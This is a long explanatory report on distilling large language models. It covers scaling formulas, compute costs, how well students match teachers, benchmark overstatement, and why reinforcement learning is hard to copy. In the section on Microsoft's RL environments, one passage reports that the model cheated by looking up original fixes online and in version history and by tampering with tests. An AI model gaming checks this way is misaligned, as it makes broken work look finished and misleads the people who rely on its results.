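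The first formula predicts a model's loss after ordinary pretraining. Loss here is the average cross-entropy on text the model hasn't seen, and lower is better.

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. The second formula predicts the loss of a student, Lₛ:

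Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁Lₒ))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/Nₛ^α′ + B′/Dₛ^β′)^γ′

Lₜ is the teacher's loss, and Lₒ is the loss the same student would have reached through ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. Everything after the first plus sign measures how badly the student copies its teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters (Nₛ) and more tokens (Dₛ). The middle factors depend on how Lₜ compares with Lₒ. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through Lₜ.

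The following example applies the formulas, with their published constants, to a student with 1 billion parameters and a teacher with a loss of 2.1.

| Tokens the student trains on | Loss after ordinary pretraining | Loss after distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.29 |
| 300 billion | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 10 trillion | 2.10 | 2.14 |

Distillation beats ordinary pretraining when the student trains on little text, but the advantage disappears at about 300 billion tokens, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP of student training. Beyond that, the student does better with the real text than with the teacher's imperfect model of it. This crossover comes later for larger students when the lab can choose the best teacher for each one. Ordinary pretraining still catches up eventually, because the teacher changes how the student learns but not what a model of that size can represent.

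A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. With 20 billion tokens, replacing the teacher in this example with one whose loss is 1.7 lowers the student's loss to 2.25, but a teacher with a loss of 1.4 raises it to 2.35. These figures are extrapolations, since both teachers would be better than any in the experiments. Busbridge and colleagues also observed this capacity gap in their own runs. As the teacher improved, it became harder for the student to match, until the extra difficulty outweighed the gain. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites later work in which the benefits of stronger teachers leveled off or reversed.

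The formula always predicts that the student will be worse than its teacher, because every term after Lₜ is positive. This is a flaw that matters for followers. In some of the experiments, a student larger than its teacher ended up with a lower loss.

Whether distillation saves compute overall depends on who pays for the teacher. In simplified form, the total cost is:

FLOP ≈ 6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

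Here Nₜ is the teacher's size and Dₜ is the number of tokens it trained on. The first term covers training the student, the second covers running the teacher over the student's text, and the third covers training the teacher. If the teacher already exists, the third term disappears, and if someone has also saved the teacher's probabilities, the second does too.

With an existing teacher, distillation takes less compute than ordinary pretraining up to the crossover. In two examples from Busbridge and colleagues, a 10-billion-parameter student reached a certain loss with about half as much compute, and a 500-million-parameter student with about three quarters as much. Their main finding is that training a teacher for a single student never beats using the same compute to train the student directly. They label the savings in the two examples as including the teacher's training, which contradicts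 that finding, so the figures probably include only the compute for running the teacher.

A follower using a rival's API doesn't pay to train the teacher, but it doesn't get the full probabilities that these formulas assume. With an open-weight teacher, it gets those probabilities and still doesn't pay for the teacher's training, but the teacher can be no more capable than the best open model.

Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for training on a teacher's written answers, but they didn't test this. They trained their models on ordinary English web text, which isn't well suited to studying reasoning. That may be one reason their savings are smaller than the several-fold gain Epoch guesses from benchmark results.

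### Three students from one teacher

One practical example of the costs comes from Apertus, an open project that publishes its training data and methods as well as its weights. In *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) used the project's existing 8-billion-parameter model to pretrain three smaller ones.

| Step | Tokens (trillion) | Compute (10²² FLOP) |
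| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pretraining of the 8-billion-parameter teacher | 15 | 37 |
| Running the teacher to record its probabilities | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Training the 0.5-billion-parameter student | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Training the 1.5-billion-parameter student | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Training the 4-billion-parameter student | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The four distillation steps add up to 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 12% of the compute used to train the teacher. (The paper's text gives a total of 2.4 × 10²², which doesn't match its table.) All these figures are about half what the usual rule would give, but that doesn't affect the percentage. Panferov and colleagues estimate that Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B alone took 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

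The researchers ran the teacher over the text once and reused the results for all three students. Running it separately for each would have raised the total from 4.4 to 7.2 × 10²² FLOP. Reusing the results required storing them. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that saving every probability for about 2 trillion tokens would take roughly 260 petabytes, even with a fairly small vocabulary. Panferov and colleagues kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each position and needed 1.5 petabytes after compression.

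If the teacher hadn't existed, the project would have cost more than nine times as much. Some of the saving may also have come from training the students only on the most carefully filtered part of the original data, rather than from the teacher.

### A substitute for compute or for data?

Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone," since a lab that is short of chips can have its training text generated on someone else's. Olmo 3 is a good example. Most of its reasoning data came from open-weight teachers such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which the team lacked the machines to run.

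Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks Chinese labs mainly lack data. American labs buy it from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay software engineers, consultants and other professionals to label and evaluate material. Xu visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and found no comparable industry in China. One team had tried Chinese vendors but considered the quality too poor to be worth the money. A shortage of data would also explain why some labs rely on distillation more than others. Teams inside Alibaba, ByteDance or Xiaomi can use data from the rest of the company, while independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax can't.

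Paying experts $50 an hour to write DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, at an hour each, would cost $40 million, compared with about $65,000 to generate them through an API. But in practice, a lab that hired experts would ask for far fewer examples and choose them more carefully. The two sources also overlap, because a teacher model's answers draw on expert work that its developer has already paid for.

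DeepSeek's figures suggest that generating the text isn't the main obstacle for a large developer. At the rate it reported, producing 100 billion tokens would take about 116,000 chip hours, or two and a half days on the cluster that trained V3. A lab of that size can produce plenty of text without Claude, but it may still need Claude for text that its own models can't yet write.

That supports Xu's view for the larger Chinese labs, at least for generating text. But the teacher's advantage also came from compute, including the experiments and RL runs that made it better than the follower's own model. Xu considers a data industry much easier to build than a domestic supply of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and a Chinese lab could eventually hire experts to replace the data. It would still need chips to reproduce the leader's experiments.

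## How much of the teacher's ability does the student gain?

A student trained on a teacher's written reasoning can score within a few points of the teacher on competition math. It gains much less of the teacher's factual knowledge, and small students fall well short on both. Students already lagged behind their teachers in factual knowledge in 2023, before there were reasoning models to learn from.

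### Style without knowledge

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

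The students did much worse on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scored 20% before training on the conversations and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on more conversations didn't help with facts, coding or problem solving, but starting from a larger model did.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student with the most training also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original LLaMA. When the researchers asked how one RL algorithm improves on another, a student gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker with no background in the subject could easily miss the errors.

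Imitating a single narrow skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%, closing 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't learn in pretraining may teach it to guess. The researchers therefore recommended improving base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

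### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek's distilled models of January 2025 did far better with the same basic method, SFT on a teacher's text, but several things had changed at once. The examples included full reasoning traces, the training data had almost thirty times as many tokens as in the largest 2023 experiment, and the students started from stronger models. DeepSeek also tested them more on solving problems than on recalling facts.

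The traces themselves seem to matter. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model solved 3% of a set of grade-school math problems after training on questions and answers, and over 50% after training on traces from GPT, Claude or Gemini. On harder problems, the traces added at most about five points.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt, as reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. AIME is an American high-school competition with 30 difficult problems a year, and MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

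| Model | Parameters (billion) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 (37 active) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek's base model, fine-tuned on the same examples | 671 (37 active) | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
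| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | not public | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

Math ability transfers well. The largest student scores 97% as high as R1 on MATH-500 and 91% as high on AIME. Its actual teacher was a little weaker than R1, because DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples with an unfinished version of R1 that scored about 74% on AIME. Even the smallest student beats GPT-4o at math, though it scores 16 points lower than GPT-4o on GPQA.

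GPQA scores overstate ability, because a model that guesses among the four options gets 25%. Counting only the points above guessing, the largest student keeps 80% of R1's score and the smallest keeps 19%. Only about 1% of the training examples were science problems, yet DeepSeek's own base model scored 71.2% after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the same examples as a step toward R1. The 32-billion-parameter student scored nine points lower, so the gap is mostly due to its base model, much as Gudibande and colleagues would have predicted.

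*DeepDistill* (2025) found a similar split with a larger student. A 72-billion-parameter model trained only by SFT scored 79.2% on AIME, nearly level with R1. On GPQA it scored 65.7%, six points below R1 and slightly below the paper's 32-billion-parameter model. So more than doubling the student's size does not always transfer more of the teacher's ability in science.

Small students lose reliability more than they lose the ability to find an answer at all. DeepSeek also had its students attempt each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. The 7-billion-parameter student then scored 83.3%, the same as the one with 32 billion, while R1 reached 86.7% by majority vote. (The smallest student only got to 52.7%.)

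*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested on-policy distillation on small models. The improvement came from problems the student could already solve some of the time. In all 27 combinations of training route, model size and test, the student solved fewer problems in one attempt after distillation than it had solved at least once in many attempts before. On the hardest test, AIME 2026, students with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters that wrote out their reasoning scored at most a tenth as much as their teacher.

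Unreliable models do especially badly on tests that require several right answers together. This might explain why distilled models did much worse than other reasoning models on the FANToM test in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), since a model scores only if it answers every question of a given type correctly. The paper doesn't explain the result, and distilled models also tend to be smaller than the models they are compared with.

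A larger student may also need fewer examples. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) used 105,000 examples, about an eighth as many as DeepSeek, and its 32-billion-parameter student scored almost the same as DeepSeek's, with 70.0% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA. Its 7-billion-parameter student scored 43.3% on AIME, compared with 55.5% for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student had the advantage of starting from a version of Qwen specialized in math, so the number of examples may not account for the whole difference.

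### The strongest model was not the best teacher

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes a good set of reasoning examples. Their final dataset, OpenThoughts 3, has 850,000 examples in math, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. They used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, without reinforcement learning. The model's average score on 12 tests rose from 24.0% to 55.3%, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's student of the same size.

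The reported gains over DeepSeek's student are 15.3 points on AIME 2025, 17.2 on recent programming problems and 20.5 on GPQA. The size of the GPQA gain depends heavily on which score is used for DeepSeek's student. Guha and colleagues measured it at 33.2%, whereas DeepSeek had reported 49.1%, which would make the gain less than five points.

They also set aside four tests until they had settled on their recipe. After training on a million examples of reasoning in math, code and science, the student's score on one of these tests, a university-run math competition from February 2025, rose from 2.0% to 42.7%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which asks for expert knowledge in many fields, it fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

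To compare teachers, the researchers generated 31,600 examples with each one and trained a copy of the same student model on each set. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 was stronger on several tests, by 8 points on GPQA and 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems. When the examples were math problems, QwQ's students averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for R1's and 30.6% for those of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

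QwQ's advantage may be a case of the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues found in pretraining, but R1 and QwQ differ in many ways besides strength. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that even weak teachers can be useful in pretraining. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters made its student 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data, but 1.6% better at predicting other high-quality text.

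Guha and colleagues tried a range of filters on the teacher's answers, and none clearly beat training on all of them, right or wrong. The choice of questions mattered much more. The best source of coding questions produced a student that scored about 17 points higher than the worst source did.

### Does distillation save several times the compute?

Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows a compute gap several times over draws on R1's students, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models.

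For models distilled from R1, the compute saved depends heavily on the test. They reached GPQA scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and MATH scores that would have taken orders of magnitude more. Epoch considers these results too dependent on particular benchmarks, so for its broader estimate it looks for students that keep around 95% of their teacher's performance across many domains. DeepSeek's largest Qwen student keeps that much of R1's performance on MATH-500 but not on AIME or GPQA.

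Estimates of savings based on R1's students also need to include the compute used to pretrain the students' base models. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch's estimate for R1 is only slightly higher, at 4 × 10²⁴. Distillation saved DeepSeek from running RL on the student, which did much better than other models of its size, but getting close to R1 still took almost as much total compute as R1 itself.

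Epoch also mistakenly writes that these students learned from R1's full probabilities. DeepSeek used only written examples, so the result is more relevant to a lab that buys text through an API, as long as the lab can get the reasoning traces.

Epoch's evidence from Olmo 3 covers a wider range of tests. Epoch says the model outperforms the best open models of its size after training on one-sixth as many tokens. *Olmo 3* makes the more modest claim that the model narrows the gap to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B beats Qwen3 32B on seven of the 16 tests in the paper's main comparison and trails it on the other nine. It leads by 7 points on AIME 2025 and trails by 10 on GPQA.

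Because the two models are the same size, a sixth of the tokens means roughly a sixth of the pretraining compute. Distillation doesn't explain all of that reduction. Olmo's developers also improved their selection of pretraining data and used a lot of RL, so Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper bound. The comparison also leaves out the compute Olmo's developers used to generate examples with other models.

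OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by how fast they run. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time in head-to-head comparisons, but similar votes also made the imitation models of 2023 look as good as ChatGPT. Epoch acknowledges that the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks and often struggle to recall knowledge. OpenAI can also use its own models' probabilities and internal states, which a rival can't. A smaller model is cheaper to run, but you can't tell from its size alone how much compute went into training it.

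The three cases measure the saving in different units (pretraining compute, tokens and parameters), so they can't be soundly combined into one factor. A severalfold saving is plausible for a student that needs to be good at math and code, but there is little evidence for it when the student has to match its teacher in every area. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

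### Fresh and private tests

A distilled model may look better than it is if its developers tuned it to well-known benchmarks, or if its training data included the benchmark problems. Testing the model on new problems can reveal this.

AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, just after DeepSeek released its students. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter student averaged about 71% on the 2024 problems and 57% on the 2025 problems over dozens of runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter student fell from 52% to 39% and the smallest student from 29% to 22%. R1 itself fell less, from 79.8% to 75%, by DeepSeek's account.

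The students therefore lost 20% to 25% of their scores, and the teacher lost about 6%. Some of that could be chance. Single runs of the largest student ranged from 60% to 80% on the 2024 problems, and DeepSeek's figure for R1 seems to cover only one of the year's two 15-question papers. But all three students dropped by a similar proportion, which suggests that their AIME 2024 scores somewhat overstated their ability. They still solved far more of the new problems than models without reasoning training did.

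In the repeated runs, the largest student also scored about 67% on GPQA, five points above DeepSeek's figure. The gap in science may therefore be smaller than the table shows, though nobody ran R1 through the same procedure.

DeepSeek V4 is a more recent example, which DeepSeek built partly by distilling its own models. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, evaluated V4 on benchmarks it had chosen before seeing any results. V4 was competitive with the American frontier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report but did worse on some others, including a private set of puzzles and PortBench, an unpublished software engineering test. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) gives the PortBench scores as 44% for V4 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is decent evidence that public benchmarks overstated V4's abilities, but weak evidence that distillation was the cause, because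 any developer can tune a model to popular tests or report only the tests it does well on.

Controlled experiments are more informative about distillation itself. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters learned from one with 32 billion on narrow sets of problems. It reached 99.3% of its teacher's score on the kinds of tasks it had practiced. On other kinds, it scored about 3 points lower than before the training, even though the teacher was better than the student at those tasks too. Developers who test only the kinds of tasks the student practiced could therefore miss the decline.

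Students can also improve on tasks outside their training. *ActionOPD* (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to copy a teacher's decisions in two collections of practice environments for AI agents. The students improved by an average of 3.3 to 6.9 points on four benchmarks that were not used in training. More varied practice may explain the difference from the earlier result, but the two experiments' methods differ too much to be sure.

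Distillation can work very well for a single well-defined skill, even on unseen material. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) had five frontier models score sentences in 10,000 documents to predict which ones would hold readers' attention, then trained an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on the combined scores. In a test on new documents, with rules fixed in advance, the student kept 90% of the five models' combined knowledge of the task and matched the best of the five. A model with 150 million parameters kept 63% of the five models' advantage over a simple baseline.

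### Which abilities transfer cheaply

Olmo 3's developers ran the same tests on DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student and Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5 32B. Both come from the same base model, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what training on a few billion tokens of R1's output can and can't add.

| Test | What it measures | Alibaba's version | R1's student | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
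| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 24.1 | 69.4 | +45.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition math | 13.4 | 56.3 | +42.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 49.9 | 79.5 | +29.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 44.6 | 61.8 | +17.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 84.6 | 88.0 | +3.4 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 28.0 | 26.7 | −1.3 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.7 | 23.8 | −12.9 |

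The largest gains are in tasks that a model can work through in writing, using knowledge it already has. Scores on logic puzzles improved as much as scores on competition math, even though DeepSeek's dataset contained only about 10,000 logic examples, so the student seems to have learned a general habit of working step by step. Scores on science questions, which need both reasoning and knowledge, improved less. Recall of facts didn't improve at all, which was also the case in 2023.

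The drop in following instructions is harder to interpret. Alibaba's version went through Alibaba's own post-training, which DeepSeek's student missed because it started from the base model. The student may also have gained little from R1 because R1 was hardly better than Alibaba's version at this skill. On IFEval, a similar test, R1 scored 83.3% in DeepSeek's own evaluation, and Olmo's developers measured 81.9% for Alibaba's version.

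A student can also gain knowledge through distillation, but it needs examples of the particular knowledge it lacks, as the 2023 experiment with 6,000 factual questions showed. This is practical for a lab that wants a specialist model, but a lab that wants everything the teacher knows would need examples from every field, and at some point it would do better to pretrain a stronger base model.

Lambert expects a frontier model's answers to help most when a lab moves into a new domain, such as the research-level physics problems in the CritPt benchmark, where American labs are far ahead. The lab can use those answers for a first round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but it still needs a long process of filtering, more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning before its own model is competitive.

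## Do reinforcement learning and agentic training make models harder to distill?

Reinforcement learning and agentic training make distillation less complete. A follower can still copy enough from a teacher to give its student a strong start on agentic tasks, which require many steps and tools. But the student then needs training on its own attempts at those tasks, which its developer can't buy through an API.

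### Why a lab can't buy practice

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone else's model can write all the training text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student has to write it. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that DeepSeek introduced, has the student attempt each problem several times and compares the scores:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the student makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, their scores are identical, so the student learns nothing from them.

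Another model's attempts don't fit this procedure. In principle, engineers could correct for the difference between the two models by using the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the text. But APIs rarely reveal the teacher's probabilities, and the ratio can become extreme in long texts. If the student gives each token a probability 1% higher than the teacher did, the ratio over 1,000 tokens is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Labs even discard a student's own attempts when they get too old. According to *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the reasoning model of the same name, Microsoft AI discards attempts from any version of the model more than 40 updates out of date.

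Generating these attempts takes up most of the chips. In Microsoft's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated attempts and only 768 updated the model. Even at $2 per chip hour, which is low for such new chips, the job would cost about $233,000 a day. DeepSeek's entire RL run for R1-Zero in early 2025 cost $202,000. Interconnects says the biggest reason distillation has become harder is that generation takes most of the compute in RL and can't come from another model.

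The student model also needs environments to practice in. For software engineering, Microsoft began with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and filtered them to 4.87 million that were linked to a reported issue. An AI agent then tried to build a working copy of each project as it stood before the change. It succeeded for 2.08 million, but only 265,617 (5.5% of the 4.87 million) passed all the later checks, such as whether the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. Microsoft also had to stop the model from cheating, after it searched the internet for the original fix, looked for it in the project's version history, and tampered with the tests.

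### Small errors on long tasks

An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete 90% of the 100-step tasks, it would need to cut its error rate to about 0.1% per step.

Real agents can sometimes repair their mistakes. If e is the error rate, r the share of errors that the agent repairs, and n the number of steps, then

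chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps in a 100-step task, repairing half of its mistakes raises its success rate to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. So an agent can become reliable by learning to recover from mistakes, without making fewer of them.

Examples copied from a teacher model are poorly suited to teaching a student to recover from its mistakes, because a good teacher seldom makes the same ones. Developers can make this worse by keeping only the cleanest examples. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) describes a search agent whose training began with supervised fine-tuning on examples from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5. When the teacher had solved a task in several ways, the developers kept only the shortest correct solution. This makes sense for teaching efficient search but probably removes many examples of recovery.

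Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, had more success with nearly the opposite filter, which dropped examples in which the teacher took fewer than five turns. Results improved even when they compared datasets with the same number of tokens. Longer examples may show the teacher checking and fixing more of its work, though they may also just come from harder tasks.

### What students gain from specialist teachers

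*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Xiaomi and several universities, provides a more direct test. It studies multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the method behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on general examples, made three copies of the result, and used RL to specialize one each in math, following instructions, and software engineering. They then tried several ways of getting all three skills into one student.

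The table compares SFT on the specialists' written attempts with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, by how much of each specialist's improvement the student picked up.

| Skill | SFT on the specialist's attempts | Specialist scores the student's attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math | 81% | 91% |
| Following instructions | 101% | 95% |
| Software engineering | 65% | 95% |

Copying worked well for following instructions, where a task usually takes a single answer, and worst for software engineering, where the agent could take up to 50 turns. You would expect this if errors accumulate, but the evidence is modest. The difference in software engineering is 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bug reports, and Ma and colleagues ran each task only once.

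The method is also quick. The student came close to the software specialist's performance after about 30,000 attempts, whereas ordinary RL on all three skills together needed 150,000 to 180,000. But training the software specialist had already taken about 150,000 attempts, so the method lets a lab combine the results of several finished RL runs but doesn't replace RL.

A lab could try to skip those runs by using a rival's model as the specialist, but that model could be a poor teacher for this method even if its API returned all the necessary probabilities. Ma and colleagues replaced their math specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at math. The student's average on two AIME competitions fell from 50.0% before the training to 48.6% after it. In a variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, the score fell to below 1%. The large model's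 probabilities were too different from the student's, with an initial divergence about five times as large as with the in-house specialist. On-policy distillation from a larger model has worked elsewhere, including in the Qwen team's own experiments, so an outside teacher can sometimes help.

*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the other models whose developers have adopted the method. Lambert and Timbers describe DeepSeek's switch to it in slides for a post-training course. For V3.2, in December 2025, the company trained six specialists and combined them by SFT. For V4, in April 2026, it trained more than ten and used multi-teacher on-policy distillation instead.

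The method still needs careful tuning. *Open-MOPD* (2026) reports that skills transferred unevenly to a 3-billion-parameter student even when every prompt went to the right specialist, partly because a skill's share of training depends on how many tokens its answers contain, not on how many prompts the developer includes.

### Learning to reason without a teacher

DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a model can learn to reason without any examples to copy. It instructed the base version of V3 to write its reasoning before its answer, then ran RL with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers got much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on a small set of readable examples before starting RL.

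Microsoft did something similar with MAI-Thinking-1. It left model-written text out of pretraining as far as it could, and began RL with a model that it had never trained on reasoning traces. Microsoft AI explains that it considers imitation a faster way to acquire abilities but a weaker basis for long RL runs. (Some reasoning traces may have slipped through the filters, since the web is now full of them.)

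The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It did less well on agentic tasks, scoring 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified compared with 80.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 46.0% compared with Kimi's 66.7%. Microsoft hadn't trained it on command-line environments, which may explain the Terminal-Bench gap better than the lack of a teacher model does.

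### What a good starting point saves

R1-Zero's base model could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems, so RL had successes to reinforce from the beginning. Agents often lack this advantage. A student that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but the chance is less than 1% if it succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Microsoft's RL uses only problems that the model solves between 10% and 80% of the time. A stronger starting model can therefore learn from more problems, and harder ones become usable as it improves.

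Raoof and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model that is very bad at agentic work. The scores below are averages over SWE-bench Verified and two sets of command-line tasks.

| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.7% |
| RL only | 3.6% |
| SFT on a teacher's examples | 15.1% |
| The same SFT, then RL | 21.7% |

RL added less than one point to the original model's score but 6.6 points after SFT. The successful run took only 46 hours on 24 chips, so a much longer run might eventually have improved the original model substantially too, but a follower would like to avoid that expense.

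At a larger scale, copying alone produced large gains. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples of agents at work, which raised its average across seven agentic tests from 22.8% to 44.8% and its score on SWE-bench Verified from 29.1% to 54.0%. Two models that other developers had trained from the same base, using RL on about 4,500 tasks, averaged around 27% on the seven tests. These results show that plenty of agentic skill transfers through text, but they don't prove that copying is more efficient than RL, because the amounts of data and compute differed.

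DeepSeek made a closer comparison in its R1 paper, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B as the base model for both methods. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL, and 72.6% when DeepSeek distilled R1 into it instead.

GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was the teacher for the 100,000 examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five models that Raoof and colleagues tried as teachers, but its students did worst. On a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they scored 21.7%, compared with 28.0% for students of GLM-4.7 and 33.3% for students of Kimi K2.5. This might be partly because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning.

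A developer can also substitute RL for some of the SFT examples. A student with 8 billion parameters averaged 27.4% on the seven tests after SFT on 100,000 examples, and 27.9% after SFT on 10,000 examples followed by RL on 5,000 tasks. The extra examples helped more on SWE-bench Verified, and RL helped more on Terminal-Bench.

### Can RL find solutions the base model doesn't have?

If RL only made a model more consistent at what it could already do, new abilities would come mainly from a teacher model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for something close to this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

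RL-trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models overtook them. On one math test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one RL run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. RL had apparently concentrated the model's answers on approaches that usually worked, making it less likely to produce rare ones that would have solved other problems.

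By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored well above its base model however many attempts the two were given. Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that the student had learned new ways of reasoning from R1. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared DeepSeek's student with one trained only on the teacher's answers to questions that the base model could sometimes solve. It concluded that added knowledge, rather than new reasoning patterns, lets a distilled model solve a wider range of problems.

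This comparison covers only one distilled model and small RL runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL, or RL on tasks with many turns, would give a different result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites later work in which longer, carefully controlled RL widened the range of problems a model could solve.

Pass@k is also the wrong measure for most of a follower's purposes. An agent that can repair a program once in 256 attempts isn't much use, but one that succeeds nine times in ten can be sold. Even if RL only made that improvement in reliability, it would supply most of the commercial value, and the lab would still have to spend compute on it.

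### Thompson and Lambert on teachers in the RL era

Ben Thompson thinks RL has made distillation more important. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in his business newsletter Stratechery in July 2026, he argued that Chinese labs can use frontier models as teachers instead of building RL environments from scratch, which lets them improve quickly and at much lower cost. Western developers benefit in a similar way. According to Stratechery, Thinking Machines relied on Chinese models to give its own open-weight model a starting point for RL.

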